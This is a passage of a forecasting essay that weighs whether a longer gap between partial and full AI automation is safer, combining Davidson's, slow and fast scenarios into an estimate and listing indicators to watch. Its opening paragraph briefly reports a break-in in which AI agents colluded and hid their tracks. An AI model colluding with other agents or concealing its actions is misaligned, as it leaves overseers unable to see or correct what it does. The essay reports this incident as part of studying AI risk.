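### Whether a longer gap is safer

The main reason to expect a longer gap to be safer, given by Davidson, is that researchers can practise on weaker systems first. A small change is also less likely to surprise them than a large one, and outsiders have more chance to notice a dangerous project and stop it. If the gap were very short, the outcome would depend almost entirely on the judgment of whichever team built transformative AI first. The Hugging Face break-in was useful practice because it revealed agents colluding and hiding their tracks while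 the victim could still contain them.

But practice helps only if its lessons still apply to stronger systems. Small steps can also add up to a large risk. If a lab takes 20 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of disaster, the total risk is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). One large step with a 10% risk would be safer, although the lab would learn nothing along the way.

A longer gap also gives more companies and countries time to catch up, and safeguards have to cover each additional developer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes labs that think a slowdown may be necessary but would lose too much by starting one alone. Even if the first very capable systems are safe, they may not prevent someone else from building a dangerous one, and their owners may keep adjusting them until something goes wrong.

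At the September hearing, Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst made the same argument about countries, worrying that China would keep going if American companies slowed down. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that the Chinese government, which controls the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents loose in its own economy. That is a fair objection to the idea that China would accept no limits, but a government can strictly control AI at home and still race to build it.

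The most worrying effect may be that people get used to warnings. Each year that AI improves without a catastrophe makes the next warning sound more alarmist, and by then more businesses depend on AI and would lose money if anyone paused it. People also stop checking tools that usually work. Hardly anyone redoes a calculator's sums by hand, so one that was occasionally wrong could mislead its owner for a long time.

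Scientists have taken remote risks seriously when there was an obvious moment to do so. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and before CERN switched on its particle collider, others checked whether it could destroy the Earth. Gradual progress in AI has no such moment unless developers or governments choose one in advance.

Habituation isn't inevitable, however. Visible accidents helped make strict safety rules normal for nuclear power, and the July break-in made many people more worried about AI. But if similar incidents become frequent and each does little damage, that worry could easily fade.

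On balance, a longer gap still looks safer. Even California's quickest law took a year, so a gap of a few months would leave time only for emergency orders and voluntary action by the labs. The benefit depends on why the gap is long, since slow adoption gives workers more time but doesn't delay a dangerous system inside a lab. Governments can also gain time by responding faster. Cutting the response time from three years to one adds as much usable time as delaying the point of no return by two years, and it doesn't require every developer to slow down.

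## Combining the evidence into a forecast

The illustration below combines these response times with probabilities for the length of the gap to estimate whether governments could have a new safeguard in force before transformative AI arrived if they started preparing now. It is only an illustration because several of its inputs are guesses, and readers who have better ones can substitute them.

The gap starts when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it can readily automate all of them. Suppose AI reaches the 20% mark in December 2026 and this is the first warning sign. Suppose also that people take one year to recognise it and governments then take three years to put a safeguard in force, which is slower than California or New York was but faster than the European Union. The safeguard would take effect in December 2030, so it would come in time only if the gap is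 longer than four years.

### Starting with Davidson's probabilities

Davidson gave a 50% chance in 2023 that the gap would be shorter than three years and an 80% chance that it would be shorter than ten. Four years lies between these points, so its probability has to come from interpolation. A logarithmic scale suits a quantity that could be months or decades, because it treats a doubling from three years to six as equal to a doubling from six to twelve. On that scale, four years is 24% of the way from three to ten:

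ln(4 ÷ 3) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.24

The chance of a gap shorter than four years is therefore 50% + 0.24 × 30%, or about 57%. That leaves a 43% chance that the safeguard is ready in time.

Now suppose AI reached the 20% mark in December 2024, and two years have already passed without transformative AI. The same interpolation gives these chances:

| Length of the gap | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
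| 2 years | 59.2% |
| 4 years | 42.8% |
| 6 years | 32.7% |

We now know that the gap is longer than two years, which rules out about 41 of every 100 possible histories. Of the 59 that remain, 43 have a gap longer than four years, so the chance of a gap that long rises from 43% to 72% (42.8 ÷ 59.2).

The 72% applies to a government that started preparing in December 2024, two years ago. A government that starts today needs the gap to last four more years, or six in total, and the chance of that is 55% (32.7 ÷ 59.2). This is still higher than the 43% chance that a gap lasts four years from its start, because a gap that has already lasted two years is more likely to be a long one.

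The calculation also uses only one fact about those two years, that transformative AI didn't arrive. Anything else that happened in those years and is more likely when the gap is short would be evidence for a short gap. For example, AI seems to have started speeding up AI research. If this other evidence is 3.5 times as likely with a gap of two to four years as with a longer one, it cancels the whole rise from 43% to 72%.

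### Adding a slow case and a fast case

The slow case is based on how long past technologies took to be adopted. That history is a guide to AI capability only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI must increasingly learn from real-world use. The median gap is 25 years, which matches the lag for electricity, counted from the Niagara Falls power station, and for computers, counted from Intel's first chip. Steam took about 80 years, so the slow case includes a 10% chance of a gap longer than that. If the gap follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it has a 98% chance of exceeding four years.

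The fast case uses the November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues, who gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The middle of that range implies a median gap of about one year from December 2026, a third of Davidson's median. If every gap in Davidson's distribution shrinks to a third of its length, the chance of a gap longer than four years equals the chance Davidson gave to one longer than twelve, about 17%. That chance would be 32% using the lower end of the forecast range and just under 10% using the upper end. These estimates assume, as Lifland and colleagues do, that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

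| Case | Chance that the gap exceeds four years | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 98% | 25% | 24 points |
| Davidson | 43% | 35% | 15 points |
| Fast | 17% | 40% | 7 points |
| Combined | | 100% | 46% |

The weights are judgments. The fast case gets the most weight because it uses recent evidence from inside a leading lab, and the slow case gets the least because it relies on adoption to predict capability. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues similarly for combining the views of forecasters who disagree. When well-informed people disagree this much, anyone who sides entirely with one of them assumes that the others have seen nothing important.

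A good reason not to give the fast case even more weight is that its forecasters change their minds a lot. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, Lifland's median date for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in January 2026. Ten months later, Lifland thought it might well arrive before 2028.

The combined 46% can also mislead, because only Davidson's case gives a probability close to 50%. The safeguard almost certainly arrives in time in the slow case and probably arrives too late in the fast case.

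### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the 46%.

| Input | More favourable value | Less favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points of weight moved between the fast and slow cases | 62% (to slow) | 30% (to fast) |
| Response time | 59% (one year) | 40% (five years) |
| Recognition delay | 51% (none) | 43% (two years) |
| Chance of full automation before 2028, in the fast case | 52% (if 35%) | 43% (if 65%) |

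The forecast depends most on the weights given to the three cases. Each percentage point of weight moved from the fast case to the slow one adds about 0.8 points to the forecast. Two people who agree about response times and accept all three cases can still differ by 30 points because they disagree about whether research inside the labs will keep accelerating.

Response time has the next largest effect, and it is the input that governments control. Dating the start of the gap to 2024 matters much less, raising the combined chance only from 46% to 50% for a government that starts preparing now.

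However, this estimate assumes that a safeguard is useful until AI can do every cognitive task, and the point of no return could come earlier. If it came a year earlier, the chance would fall to 43%, the same as with a recognition delay of two years.

### What other forecasters expect

The combined estimate implies about a 41% chance that AI will be able to do all cognitive tasks by the end of 2028. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two forecasts of a similar milestone, AI becoming more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put the chance at around 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They mainly disagree about whether better AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, five years earlier than the 2045 that Ord quoted.

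Larger panels expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests). The question was about AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

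The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and superforecasters gave a date of 2047. These answers imply a more than 80% chance that the gap will last over four years from December 2026, so they fit the slow case best. But the survey came before METR's assessment of Anthropic and most of the year's mathematical results, and a new survey might give earlier dates.

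The same panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which makes a 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture. Superforecasters' average expectation had risen by about 0.4 of a level in nine months, twice as much as the experts'.

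*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, asks people to predict directly the time between "weak AGI", a system that passes a short list of tests, and the first superintelligence. In October 2025, the median of 332 forecasters was about 33 months, and the middle half of Metaculus's distribution ran from 9 months to 11 years. Interpolating this distribution in the same way as Davidson's numbers gives a 43% chance of more than four years.

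The exact match with Davidson is a coincidence, because the two intervals have different starts and ends. An older question, Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), is about a superintelligence that only answers questions. In February 2025 the median forecast was 19 months, and interpolation gives a 36% chance of more than four years. Forecasters also put the chance of more than 30 years at nearly 15%. The two questions are scheduled to resolve in 2200 and 2300, so forecasters are unlikely to be rewarded for accuracy.

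### How wording moved a date by 70 years

The best-known survey of AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every *occupation*.

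| Question | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 2027 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2037 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Yet the median forecast dates for the two are 69 years apart, and surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Both questions told people to think about feasibility and not adoption, but the word "occupation" may have led some to think about adoption anyway. Before answering about all occupations, people also had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name a job that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking of a hard case may have made full automation seem further away. Only the question about tasks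 told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Some researchers named the year by which a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and their answers put AI that could do all tasks 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years.

Analysing the survey answers adds further uncertainty. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that getting a single date requires fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, and both steps involve judgment. People who gave probabilities for fixed years were usually asked about dates up to 50 years away. The 2116 date is 93 years after the survey, so it depends heavily on how the chosen curves extend beyond the range people were asked about.

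It would therefore be a mistake to treat 2047, 2116 or their average as the profession's view. Changes in answers to the same question are more informative. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Researchers clearly came to expect faster progress, even though we can't tell from the surveys which date they believed.

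Panels of experts have similar problems. According to a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct a 23% figure for "rapid progress" because the question had asked people to predict what the panel would say. Someone who expects 23% of colleagues to choose a scenario may think the scenario itself is much more or less likely than that. The institute's 2050 date is also partly a prediction about the panel, since it is the year when most members would agree that the milestone had been reached.

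### Who has been right so far

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

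The table combines Todd's examples with results from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which scored forecasts from 421 people. Most of them were fairly new to AI work, and many expected rapid progress.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
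| Score on the hard mathematics test FrontierMath at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's revenue at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's group) | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion |
| Score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI's group) | 88% | 80.9% |
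| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem, 2025 (Epoch AI's group) | 2% | 0.6% |

Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Many of these errors have the same cause, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent errors would be. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster pace would last. A forecaster who expected it to end would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, as well as revenue.

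Most forecasters, however, correctly expected little change in output or employment by now. So the record is a reason to expect capabilities to arrive sooner than panels predict, but not to expect faster economic growth. It is also hard to use the record to choose between the fast and slow cases. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as people who expected it later.

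The scenario *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a useful test of the fast case because it made many dated predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and the authors later raised that figure to roughly 75%. At 75%, events that take a year in the scenario take 16 months. Although progress on most measures has been slower than the scenario predicted, METR's estimate of how much AI now speeds up research is five months ahead of it, and that measure matters most for the length of the gap between broadly useful and transformative AI.

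Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is another forecast that can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, using its own, more precise definition. A miss by a few months would fit Todd's finding about company leaders and would hardly count against the fast case, but a miss by several years would count against it.

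### What to watch

These observations should change the estimate. Most of the thresholds are judgments, set so that if the present trend continues, the result will fall between them or close to one of them.

| Observation | Date | Shorten the estimate if | Lengthen it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up overall progress at a leading lab, in an outside assessment | November 2027 | 3 times or more | 1.7 times or less |
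| How much AI speeds up programmers at the labs | August 2027 | 6 times or more | Under 3 times |
| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time (METR) | December 2027 | 40 hours or more | Under 8 hours |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index, with human judges | December 2027 | Over 50% | Under 30% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined run-rate revenue | August 2027 | Over $300 billion | Under $200 billion |
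| AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed | December 2027 | Both exist by July | Either is still missing |
| Superhuman AI researcher | December 2028 | It exists by the end of 2027 | Nothing close exists |
| Binding slowdown that covers all leading developers | December 2027 | No change | It is in force |

The first row matters most because the weights depend on it. If the speed-up doubled every year from 1.7 in November 2026, it would reach 3.4 a year later. If it stayed at 1.7, the fast case would lose much of its support.

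The threshold for programmers comes from Kokotajlo's inputs in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which imply a speed-up of about 6.3 by August 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight hours on software tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. AI had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, close to what both groups had predicted for the end of 2026. It would therefore not be surprising if AI reached eight hours in 2027, and a failure to do so would be a sign of a real slowdown.

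Erdil, who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, predicted the games and the laundry for 2027. AI falling short of a sceptic's forecast is stronger evidence for a long gap than AI falling short of an enthusiast's. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down. If development is deliberately slowed, the absence of such a researcher would show only that the slowdown had worked.

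The simplest way to use the table is to move weight between the cases. For example, if the speed-up at a leading lab reached 3, moving ten points from the slow case to the fast one would reduce the combined chance from 46% to about 38%. But the rows are not independent, since one much better model could raise the scores, the revenue and the programmers' speed at once. Moving ten points for each would count the same model several times.
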